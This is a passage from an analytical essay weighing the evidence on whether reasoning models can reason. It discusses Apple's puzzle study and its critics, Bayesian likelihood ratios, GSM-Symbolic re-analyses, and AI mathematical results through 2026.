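| Model | Share of failures: gave up | Share of failures: tried and went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 94.9% |

The two reasoning models at the centre of Apple's experiments mostly gave up, which supports Goedecke's explanation. But the percentages combine puzzles of all sizes, and both models refused nearly all of the largest ones, so the figures don't show what happened at eight disks, where Apple's simulator found wrong moves. Models that seldom gave up also failed, so giving up cannot be the whole explanation.

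Igbinedion and colleagues call the behaviour "context anxiety", although they detect it only from remarks in a model's output and have no evidence of a feeling. After each answer, they asked the model how many tokens it thought the solution had needed. Models overestimated by about 24 percent when they had made such remarks and underestimated by 19 percent when they had not. The researchers then trained a model on correct solutions that contained no such remarks. This cut the remarks by more than half and improved accuracy more than training on all the correct solutions did. At least part of the failure therefore came from behaviour that training can change, which does not fit well with a "fundamental" limit.

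Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure at the 11-move River Crossing puzzle is better evidence of a missing ability than failure at a long puzzle, because the task is too short to be tedious. The model seems to have lacked a reliable way to check its moves against the rules as it planned. Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve the same puzzle, so not all reasoning models had this weakness.

### How people would do

Many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks. Marcus calls this a weakness in the paper's argument and offers two replies. One is that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably, so an AI should do better than people. That is a reasonable demand to make of a product, but it doesn't help show that the models can't reason. If people who fail at eight disks can still reason, the same failure can't rule out reasoning in a model.

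Marcus also replies that people fail largely because they lack memory, and that a system with gigabytes of it should not have that excuse. But most of those gigabytes hold what the model learned in training. The model keeps track of a puzzle through the text of the prompt and its own output. That text contains every move so far, but the model has to work out the disks' current positions from those moves unless it writes the positions down as it goes.

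A measured human success rate on eight disks is hard to find because psychologists tend to use smaller towers. *Different delayed consequences of attaining a plateau phase* reports on 26 undergraduates who practised the four-disk puzzle, which takes 15 moves. *The developmental trajectories of executive function from adolescence to old age* also used four disks, with problems of three to ten moves. In *Influence of allelic variations in relation to norepinephrine and mineralocorticoid receptors*, a pilot study of psychopathic traits, participants had five minutes and worked up to five disks. Claude was nearly perfect at all these sizes.

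The conditions also differed. In both four-disk studies, participants saw the disks on a screen and moved them one at a time, so the computer tracked the position for them. The researchers who tested undergraduates also excluded unusually fast participants, who might have encountered the puzzle before, whereas every model Apple tested had almost certainly encountered it.

By Firestone's standard, a fair comparison would put people under the models' conditions, writing out all 255 moves without a board and failing at the first illegal move. Someone with a 1 percent chance of error on each move would finish without a mistake only about 8 percent of the time (0.99^255 ≈ 0.08). Neither Apple's researchers nor their critics appear to have run such a test, so nobody can say whether people would do better or worse than Claude.

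The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other creatures against an inflated picture of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies it to researchers who expect near-perfect accuracy from a model while overlooking people's mistakes. The Guardian's headline about "puzzles a child can do" is a good example, because it compares a child who has a small wooden tower with a model that has a large tower and no board.

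### What the supplied method shows

Mirzadeh told Marcus that the team was not claiming that people have no limits. He said their argument rests on the experiment in which the prompt gave the model the solution method, so that "all it has to do is follow the steps". The models did no better with the method than without it.

That result suggests that the models have trouble carrying out the method rather than finding it. Opus and Lawsen add that each move in the Tower of Hanoi is trivial to decide. That makes the failure look worse, but it also makes it less informative about how the models would handle a problem that requires real decisions.

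Mirzadeh's conclusion that the process is not logical also assumes that a logical process would not make mistakes, but people who can reason still make them. A beginner who can't solve the puzzle would probably improve a good deal after hearing the method. Someone who already knows the method would gain nothing from hearing it again and could still lose their place somewhere in 255 moves. The models resemble the second person, and nobody would say that this person can't reason.

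The way the models failed better supports Mirzadeh's view. Shojaee and colleagues report that on large puzzles, Claude often stuck with an early wrong solution and used the rest of its token budget without recovering. It also sometimes made its first mistake earlier in a larger Tower of Hanoi puzzle than in a smaller one. People who know a method also make mistakes, but they can often notice one and go back. Without human data, this comparison with people is a guess, and part of the evidence comes from chains of thought, which Kambhampati considers a poor guide to what a model is doing.

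### Code and the Chinese room

A model that can't list the moves for a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle can still write a short program that does. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple did not allow this. In the revised version, they explain that they wanted to see whether a model could understand a problem and carry out the steps. Standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a correct program might be mere recall. They compare the model to a student who complains about having to integrate by hand when software would give the answer. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands the method.

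The comparison is a good defence of banning software but a weaker defence of the rest of the test. A teacher checking understanding would set a few integrals of moderate length and give marks for method, and few would set a calculation of several hundred steps and give no marks after one mistake.

The researchers also cite the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rulebook to choose which symbols to pass back. To the people outside, the replies look like a fluent speaker's. Searle argued that the person understands none of it, and that a computer running a program is in the same position. Apple's researchers take from this that someone can use a tool well without understanding the problem.

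Searle's thought experiment does not support the researchers' test, however. The person in the room follows written rules without a mistake, which is what the researchers asked the models to do when they supplied the method. If Searle is right, even a model that correctly listed all 1,023 moves for ten disks would not have shown understanding. His argument gives a reason to distrust success, but no reason to treat failure, or the use of code, as proof that understanding is missing.

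Shojaee and colleagues also ask how anyone can expect a model to write complex code if it can't reliably carry out steps on its own. But according to Quanta Magazine, AI agents have transformed software engineering since the fall of 2025. A model can evidently be good at writing programs even if it is poor at long manual procedures.

Lawrence Chan of METR questions whether models should be tested without tools. The Decoder quotes him as saying that a language model with a simple code interpreter to run the programs it writes "definitely can" do what Apple's researchers call generalized reasoning. ChatGPT comes with such an interpreter, so he sees no reason to limit a discussion of AGI to the model alone. He also points out that people catch a ball using learned shortcuts rather than solving the equations of its flight, and that nobody considers this a failing.

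Which side is right depends on the claim being tested. Marcus doubts that language models *on their own* will lead to AGI, so a test of his view has to exclude tools, but a test of what AI systems can do has to include them. Chan's answer leaves out the exact execution that the models were bad at, because the interpreter takes it over. The model still has to recognize the problem and state a method that works, which is more valuable for most purposes.

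Apple's researchers accept that letting the model write code would be informative where no known program solves the problem and the model has to devise one. Both sides could therefore agree on a test that allows code on a new puzzle with no published solution, but the revised study does not include one.

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately describes what the model computes. A chain of thought can affect the answer without being faithful, even though it looks like a record of the process behind that answer. In 2024 a group at New York University showed that strings of meaningless dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought, helping to produce the answer without describing anything. Kambhampati's maze experiment, in which models trained on mismatched search logs still found valid paths, supports the same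 point.

Some of the text that reasoning models write has little effect. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, which tested reasoning models whose workings outsiders can examine. Between 30 and 60 percent of the steps had minimal influence on the models' answers to mathematics questions, and removing half of them barely lowered performance. Many other steps did matter. Millière and Rathkopf cite research on the internal workings of models, which found that they extract information from intermediate steps and use it to build an answer. They also cite theoretical work showing that without such steps a model of this type can't solve many problems that require a sequence of operations.

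The evidence therefore suggests that writing out steps helps a model, but that the steps don't reliably describe how it reaches its answer. People have a similar problem to some degree. On Quanta Magazine's podcast, the physicist Janna Levin said she could not report how she was putting together the sentence she was speaking. There may still be reasoning behind an inaccurate report, but a reader can't confirm it by reading the report.

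Kambhampati hypothesizes that a reasoning model instead performs "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this account, the intermediate text makes a suitable continuation more likely whatever the words mean, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. In his view, the Apple study found the point beyond which the models' training was no longer enough, and newer models have pushed that point further out, though unevenly.

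Millière and Rathkopf warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", which is dismissing a process just because it differs from the human one. They care whether the process is general. A general method for addition counts as competence even if no person would use it, while a table of memorized sums does not. Kambhampati's view avoids this chauvinism, since he doubts that the models' methods are general and does not require them to be human. The puzzle scores can't settle whether the methods are general, because accuracy could collapse on longer problems either when retrieval fails or when small errors build up in a general method.

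Research mathematics has changed the argument more than any later puzzle test. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. A proof is a series of linked steps that others can check, so producing one is reasoning in the everyday sense. The model can't have memorized the solution, because none existed. Kambhampati does not dispute the achievement, and told Quanta Magazine, "We are in wondrous times."

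How the model reached its result remains in dispute. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the model reasons as a human would and that anyone can read its chain of thought. But OpenAI released a rewritten summary instead, which two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model. Outsiders can use the summary to follow the mathematics, but not to test whether the original text produced the result. Mitchell considers it creative to combine two areas of mathematics in an unexpected way, but she would like to know how many wrong paths the model went down and how it recognized the right one.

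Her own group at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could do very well on a collection of visual analogy puzzles by using surface-level shortcuts, without the general idea that the puzzles were meant to test. A good result therefore doesn't settle how a model reached it.

Bubeck thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than how they do it. That is reasonable for proofs, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. Mitchell makes a similar allowance for AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, which scientists use without knowing how it reaches its predictions. But she also wants "the right answer for the right reason", especially in fields where answers are hard to check. In those fields, users have to rely on the process that produced the answer.

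## How far one study should change a belief about AI

People who agree about what Apple's puzzles measured can still disagree about how much the results should change anyone's mind. A reader who already expected language models to reach a limit may see the collapse in accuracy as confirmation, while a reader who remembers models overcoming earlier apparent limits may give it little weight. Both can use probability theory to state exactly where they differ.

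### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds on the hypothesis before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that current methods face a barrier to general reasoning, and that the Apple results were 90 percent likely if the barrier exists and 60 percent likely if it doesn't. These numbers are made up for illustration. In 100 such cases, the barrier would exist in 30, and the results would appear in 27 of those. They would also appear in 42 of the other 70. The barrier would therefore exist in 27 of the 69 cases with these results, so the reader's belief should rise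 from 30 to about 39 percent.

If the results were only 20 percent likely without a barrier, 14 of the 70 cases would produce them, and the belief would rise to 27 out of 41, or about 66 percent. The likelihood ratio is 1.5 in the first calculation and 4.5 in the second.

| Belief in a barrier before the study | After, if the results were 60% likely without one | After, if they were 20% likely without one |
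|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 33% |
| 30% | 39% | 66% |
| 70% | 78% | 91% |

Much of the argument about the study is over how likely its results would be if the models had no barrier to reasoning. Critics who blame the output limit, models giving up or accumulated slips are in effect saying the results would still be likely. Marcus thinks a system that could reason would manage the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, which implies that the results would be unlikely.

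How far a reader should change a belief also depends on the result. Researchers can make a puzzle as large as they like, and no model can write an endless answer, so accuracy had to reach zero at some size whether or not models face a barrier to reasoning. That finding alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Claude's failure at the River Crossing puzzle, which takes only 11 moves, has a higher ratio.

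If models will probably fail a test whether or not the belief is true, a pass should change the belief more than a failure. With the 60 percent figure, a study in which the models solved everything would have lowered the reader's belief from 30 to about 10 percent, a bigger change than the rise to 39 percent.

### Chan's argument from history

In an essay dated 11 June 2025, Lawrence Chan of METR argued that the study should change beliefs about AI only slightly. He had reproduced some of the Tower of Hanoi results and thought the paper sloppy, though no worse than an average machine learning submission. More broadly, he argued that it belonged to some 60 years of claims about the fundamental limits of neural networks, and that later systems had overcome many of those limits.

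| Claimed limit | Period | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer networks cannot compute some simple functions | late 1960s | Networks with more layers can |
| Fully connected networks cannot learn important parts of language | 1990s and 2000s | The field moved to other designs, eventually the transformer behind today's language models |
| Networks are too flexible to learn reliably from realistic amounts of data | 1990s to mid-2010s | Very large networks worked well on new data |
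| Language models string words together without regard to meaning, and cannot learn about causes | recent years | Models answered causal questions in ways that memorization alone does not explain |

The first claim comes from a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. A single-layer perceptron, an early neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold t. It cannot compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the output should be 0, so t cannot be negative. Each weight must exceed t, because either input alone should produce a 1. Because t is not negative, the sum of the two weights also exceeds t, so the network wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

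The proof is correct, and adding one layer to the network removes the problem. According to *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter on the book, researchers in the wider field read the theorems so broadly that they almost abandoned neural networks for more than a decade.

The third claim also came from mathematics. Statistical learning theory measures a model's flexibility partly by its VC dimension, the largest number of data points the model could sort into two classes in every possible way. If the VC dimension is small compared with the amount of training data, a model that fits the data should also do well on new data. Neural networks have an enormous VC dimension. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that if the theory's upper limits on error were close to the actual error, even a network with 100,000 adjustable numbers should have been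 useless on new data. But by the mid-2010s, networks with tens of millions of them were the best at recognizing images.

In 2016 Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with random labels. The networks memorized the labels almost perfectly, in at most about three and a half times the usual training time. With the correct labels, the same networks learned to classify new pictures, so their flexibility could not explain why they generalized in one case and only memorized in the other. The theory's guarantee did not cover networks this large, but that did not prove they would fail. The experiment is also a reason not to assume that a model that can memorize does nothing else.

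Chan thinks such arguments tend to have the same structure. A critic concedes that the systems do impressive things, finds a simple setting in which they fail, and concludes that their abilities are an illusion built on memorized examples. Chan puts the Apple study in this group, alongside tests made of problems that people find easy and models find hard. The best known of these tests is ARC, a set of visual puzzles created by François Chollet. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* describes Chollet's view in 2024 that the language model approach was fundamentally incapable of general reasoning.

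Chan argues that many of these critics treat reasoning as something a system either has or lacks. He thinks any agent with limited computing power relies on rules of thumb, and that the useful question is how widely those rules work. He admits that much of his own thinking feels like pattern matching.

To convince him of a fundamental limit, a critic would need either a strong trend in the data or a mathematical proof that applies to real models. The critic would also have to explain why models can nevertheless write code and hold conversations, and why the limit would persist despite researchers' efforts to remove it. He points out that GPT-3 could barely add two-digit numbers in 2020, while the models of 2025 could often finish software tasks that take a person an hour.

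Chan thought some limits of language models could plausibly last. Computing power for training cannot keep growing exponentially for long, models are sensitive to how a user words a prompt, and they make things up. He expected that if enthusiasm for language models faded, the cause would be an accumulation of such evidence rather than a single paper.

Chan's history supports part of his conclusion. If researchers regularly report failures that later models overcome, then such failures are common even without a lasting barrier, and the ratio for one more is small. But Chan listed his examples from memory. To calculate how often later models overcome reported limits, someone would also need to count the limits that lasted. Chan himself mentions one, which is that language models cannot multiply ten-digit numbers.

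Several limits on the list were also real. Single-layer networks never learned to compute Minsky and Papert's function, and researchers solved the problem with a different kind of network. The history is therefore much better evidence against the claim that a barrier will last than against the claim that current methods face one. Marcus could accept all of this and reply that the next change should be to add symbolic programs.

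A higher benchmark score does not always mean that a model has overcome a limitation. *Line Goes Up?* (2025), a critique of AI benchmarks, points out that a model trained on published test problems can learn patterns specific to the test without getting better at reasoning in general.

### Whether repeated failures add up

The skeptics' reply to Chan is that earlier research supports the study. Marcus conceded that four puzzles were few and imperfect, but said that together with dozens of earlier papers they offered "converging evidence". He had made a similar argument in October 2024. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, he listed failures at planning, long multiplication and following the rules of chess, along with a 2017 Stanford study in which distracting text caused reading programs to make mistakes. He thought the pattern was "too broad and systematic" to dismiss as isolated errors.

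Probability theory supports him if the studies are independent. Their likelihood ratios then multiply, so five studies with a modest ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 7.6, enough to raise a 30 percent belief in a barrier to about 76 percent. But if a single flaw produced all five results, they would count as one study, and the belief should rise only to 39 percent.

Two studies are independent evidence about a barrier if knowing one result would not help someone who already knew whether the barrier exists predict the other. Studies that share a method are not fully independent, because whatever distorts one result probably distorts the other. The same is true of studies that test the same models, or that are designed by one team that brings the same assumptions to each.

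Some of Marcus's examples overlap considerably by this standard. In the tests using the Tower of Hanoi, planning problems, long multiplication and Tal Linzen's artificial grammars, researchers enlarge a problem until accuracy drops. Small errors building up during long, exact work could explain much of the decline in all four. The study of distracting text adds more new evidence, because an irrelevant sentence hardly lengthens the work.

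Selective publication also makes follow-up papers hard to interpret. Marcus predicted "scores of papers reinforcing the Apple results", but both sides should have expected that, because models still fail at many things and researchers publish the failures they find. Readers can learn little from the number of such papers unless they also know how many tests the models passed.

The same complaint applies to reports of success. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) argues that claims of human-level reasoning are not properly scientific, partly because companies rarely publish failed attempts and outsiders cannot search the training data to check that a result is new. Outsiders can check some successes, such as a mathematical proof, but they cannot tell how often a model succeeds unless they also see its failures.

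### The test case: GSM-Symbolic

Apple had published a similar claim eight months before "The Illusion of Thinking", and four of the later paper's six authors worked on both. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) studied GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that had probably leaked into training data. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. A model that understood a problem should do equally well on all 50 versions.

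They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and a set called GSM-NoOp, whose problems include a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

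The team tested 25 models, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of them.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
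| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems made little difference to the strongest models' accuracy, and o1-preview still did well when the problems included extra conditions. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered every model's accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that current models cannot reason logically and instead copy reasoning steps from their training data.

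The reception resembled that of the later study. Computing's *Researchers expose flaws in LLM reasoning abilities* reported that the paper had exposed significant limitations. In Brodsky's *AI's mathematical mirage*, on IBM's website, the IBM manager Ash Minhas said the paper had "fundamentally proven that LLMs can't reason". Jess Bozorg, an IBM data scientist, was more careful, noting that the researchers had not specified what kinds of irrelevant remark they added. Marcus concluded that nobody could build reliable agents on such a foundation. Even Chan later cited the irrelevant-remark results as a better criticism of language models than the later study's puzzles.

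Desi Ivanova and two co-authors made the first detailed statistical objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts. They pointed out that 100 problems are too few to measure a small drop. For example, Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88 percent on the originals to 82.1 percent on the new versions, but a model that gets 88 out of 100 right could easily have a true success rate from about 80 to 93 percent. When they analyzed each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better.

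The 25 models were not independent either, since many were different sizes or versions of the same product. Ivanova and colleagues therefore picked seven less closely related models, in two ways, and found weak evidence of a general drop in accuracy. Harder arithmetic might explain part of it. In the example template that Apple's team printed, the original total was 62 toys, but the new versions used totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on that problem by about 4.5 percentage points, compared with its overall drop of 5.9.

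Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that the drops were not significant under their critics' assumptions, but replied that they view reasoning differently. They argued that someone who truly understands a problem should solve it every time when only the names change, so any variation counts against a model. They accept that people also slip occasionally but believe this is rare on such easy problems, though they did not test any people. If a competent but fallible reasoner would also vary a little, variation alone is weak evidence that a model cannot reason.

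Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for some problems being harder than others. Eight models showed a significant change. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight models.

The causes also seemed to differ. One small model did better when the prompt made it list the given quantities first, which suggests it had trouble keeping track of them. Another recovered when it could write code to do the arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues found just two models for which reliance on learned patterns was the only explanation left. They did not test the largest models or the effect of the irrelevant remarks, so their results weaken only the less dramatic half of Apple's study.

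*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on LessWrong, covers the problems with irrelevant remarks. Apple never released its own set, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new problems for the post, 945 of them usable. On the full set, accuracy dropped much as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then removed every problem with a remark that a sensible reader might take into account, such as a second price for the same item. On the remaining 117 problems, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between zero and two percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

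GPT-4o was the same version that was current in 2024, so its recovery cannot be due to improvements to the model. The recovery suggests that ambiguous wording in the test caused much of the original drop.

However, a language model, GPT-5.5, selected the remarks that were clearly irrelevant, and it may have kept those that were unlikely to mislead language models. A second model kept 36 percent of the remarks, compared with GPT-5.5's 12 percent, although the drop was negligible with its selection too. Some errors in Apple's published examples are also hard to attribute to ambiguity. One problem is to work out what Liam should pay now, given current prices and a remark that prices were 10 percent lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10 percent and answered $261.90.

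GSM-Symbolic therefore adds some evidence to the puzzle study, but less than readers of the two headlines might think. It tested none of the models in the main puzzle experiments, and its answers are short, so output limits and long lists of moves cannot explain its results. But largely the same team designed both studies, and in both it compared the models with an almost faultless reasoner and blamed weak reasoning before ruling out simpler causes. Finding such causes in the first study should make readers more cautious about the second.

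### What would have made the study stronger evidence

Apple's researchers could have raised the likelihood ratio by looking for results that would be expected only if there were a barrier. Ivanova and colleagues quote the statistician Philip Stark's warning that researchers who never consider what the data would look like if their theory were false are probably just confirming it. Apple's researchers published no predictions in advance and interpreted their surprising findings, such as the shrinking chains of thought, only afterwards. Their finding that supplying the method did not help would have been stronger evidence if they had predicted it and explained beforehand why the method should help a system without the barrier.

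Testing newer models would also have helped, and OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were both available before the paper went online. If the barrier is fundamental, successive models should fail at roughly the same point, whereas ordinary unreliability should shrink as models improve. Such progress is hard to see in the number of Tower of Hanoi disks a model can handle, because a model that can write an error-free list of moves four times as long gains only two disks. A fair comparison between generations should therefore count moves.

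The four puzzles are also too similar to count as four separate tests, since each asks for a complete list of moves and allows no mistakes. A broader study could have included problems with short answers that are hard to find, or the same puzzle in different words. Chan informally tried changing the wording. Models seemed to do much better at River Crossing with three pairs when he used a traditional name for it, such as "missionaries and cannibals", and they sometimes gave the right answer after a chain of thought that had failed to find it. He took this as a sign of memorized solutions and called it his best argument for the study's side. It supports the skeptics more directly than the collapse on large towers does, because only the familiarity of the wording changes, while the rules and the number of moves stay the same.

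A human baseline would have been the most direct evidence on the disputed number, the probability that a system that can reason would fail the test. If most people had failed the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi under the models' conditions, the models' failure would be about as likely whether or not they can reason, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. If nearly all had succeeded, Marcus would have had a much better reason to choose a low probability.

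## What the study implied for scaling and AGI timelines, checked against later results

Readers drew three predictions from the Apple study that can be checked against the several generations of models released between June 2025 and December 2026. They expected that letting models compute for longer would stop improving their results, that models would stay unreliable on complex or unfamiliar problems, and that systems of this kind had only a remote chance of becoming AGI. The prediction about longer computing has held up poorly, and the one about reliability fairly well. The one about AGI is unresolved, but it seems much less likely to be correct than it did.

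### From a puzzle threshold to a forecast

Inference-time scaling mattered so much in 2025 because an older source of progress, training larger models on more text, seemed to be weakening. Marcus recalled that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had conceded in November 2024 that this no longer worked as well, and had suggested that using more computing at the time of use might bring steady gains again. If those gains ran out too, the industry would have no obvious way to keep improving its models. Marcus therefore called the Apple results "bad news" for anyone counting on inference-time scaling.

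The argument for a limit to scaling depends on Apple's finding that models shortened their chains of thought on the hardest puzzles, since a model that stops with tokens to spare gains nothing from a larger budget. The argument is sound for the models Apple tested, but applying it to later models assumes that they would also stop early. Igbinedion and colleagues later found that training could partly correct this behaviour.

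The prediction about reliability requires fewer inferences. It could hold even if models improve a great deal, because a later model might solve far larger puzzles and still have a breaking point that nobody can locate beforehand.

The study can't support the prediction about AGI. The prediction assumes that the puzzle size at which models start to fail will stay roughly the same as developers train new ones, but Apple's researchers tested only one generation. Marcus's comparison with Herbert Simon's 1957 program doesn't help, because it compares the models with older software rather than with their successors.

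### From the Olympiad to open problems

The first big test came six weeks after the study, at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary prose within the contestants' time limit, and OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access. A year earlier, people had to translate the problems into a formal language for Google's silver-medal system, which took up to three days to solve some of them.

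That makes the Olympiad a fairly direct test of what a language model can do on its own, which is what Marcus doubts. Other models soon matched the result, and the mathematician Daniel Litt later told Epoch AI that basically every frontier model had reached gold on the most recent Olympiad.

Olympiad problems have known solutions and are designed to take a few hours. The unit distance problem had no known solution and was not designed to be solved quickly. The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a well-chosen square grid gives somewhat more. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the maximum stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

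OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May 2026 that one of its models had disproved Erdős's conjecture, which ruled out every positive value of ε. The mathematician Will Sawin then sharpened each step of the argument and obtained ε = 0.014114, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

The system was an internal OpenAI model. Quanta Magazine described it as a general-purpose reasoning model that solved the problem in one shot, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* called the method "a straightforward query to a chatbot". Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a simpler version. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reported that Litt found the original proof to be the first autonomous AI result that was exciting in itself.

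Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, called the result "clearly impressive" but argued it was AI-assisted, not AI-generated. *Computational Complexity* calls this a hard question. People chose the problem and tidied up the answer, but a mathematician still gets credit for a proof when a colleague supplied the problem and a third person later simplified the proof.

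Another doubt concerned the kind of results models had proved. In August the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers observed that the most notable theorems proved by language models had tended to be examples or counterexamples, a remark quoted in *OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026). The unit distance result fits this pattern, since one family of arrangements is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture. If models could only find such examples, their success might come from searching through many candidates, and would be little evidence that they can build a long general argument.

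The pattern did not last. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 78 (21 percent) were counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found a similar share among the 300 open problems that papers mention most often, where counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

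The same analysis gives the best idea of the overall pace. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than between 1992 and 2025. AI systems solved some of these, and people with heavy AI assistance solved others, so the count is a better measure of what mathematicians and models can do together than of what either can do alone.

### The Riemann hypothesis

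The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are spread out. It states that all the zeros that matter for the spread of the primes lie on a single line. If they do, the standard estimate of how many primes there are below x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x.

In August 2026, AI still could not solve the problem. Anthropic had tried with an unreleased research version of Claude, which failed but proved a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself. Within three months, it was clear that this failure had not marked the limit of what AI could do.

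On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a mathematical argument. Williams (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. There was no ordinary paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

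The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, their checks covered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier. He had asked whether the formal statement matches the real hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not some other one, and whether it exploits a bug in the checker. The maintainers used several checking programs, so a hidden error would go undetected only if all of them missed it.

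In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length Alpöge's statement describing how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had the plan to combine two ideas from a simplified "toy" version of the problem, and he steered the work to the right full-size setting. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

He gives one example for specialists. An older proof of a related theorem relies on zeros that repeat many times, which have no obvious equivalent in the whole numbers. The toy problem led the pair to imitate the effect by chaining theta lifts, operations that carry certain highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Claude proposed the length of the chain, and Alpöge expected that length to astonish other mathematicians.

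| Result | System | What people contributed | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | The problems | Olympiad graders for Google, former medallists for OpenAI |
| Unit distance, May 2026 | Internal general-purpose OpenAI model | The problem, and a simpler write-up | Outside mathematicians |
| 372 open problems, October 2026 | OpenAI model, mostly with one prompt each | A list of about 4,000 problems | Lean for 42 percent of the results |
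| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Internal Claude models | Months of guidance from an expert | Lean, with several checkers |

Lean checks a proof much as Apple's simulator checked a puzzle solution, rejecting the whole thing if one step is invalid. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not complete a 255-move puzzle under that rule. The big difference is that the models Apple tested had to write the full list of moves without feedback on mistakes, whereas Lean can flag an invalid step so that the model can try another. The Riemann proof is therefore excellent evidence of what a model can achieve with a checker and a good mathematician, but weak evidence that its unchecked output is free of errors.

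### Does more computing still help?

OpenAI's October results are the most useful evidence on inference-time scaling. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each one took 1 to 20 million tokens, about 16 to 300 times the 64,000-token limit in the Apple study, and cost $100 to $1,000. If models inevitably gave up early on hard problems, a budget that large would have been wasted.

This result doesn't isolate the effect of computing time, because the later model also had better training. A clean test would run one model on the same hard problems with several amounts of computing time, and OpenAI has not published such a test for this release. The result does show that the early stopping seen in 2025 was not a permanent feature of reasoning models.

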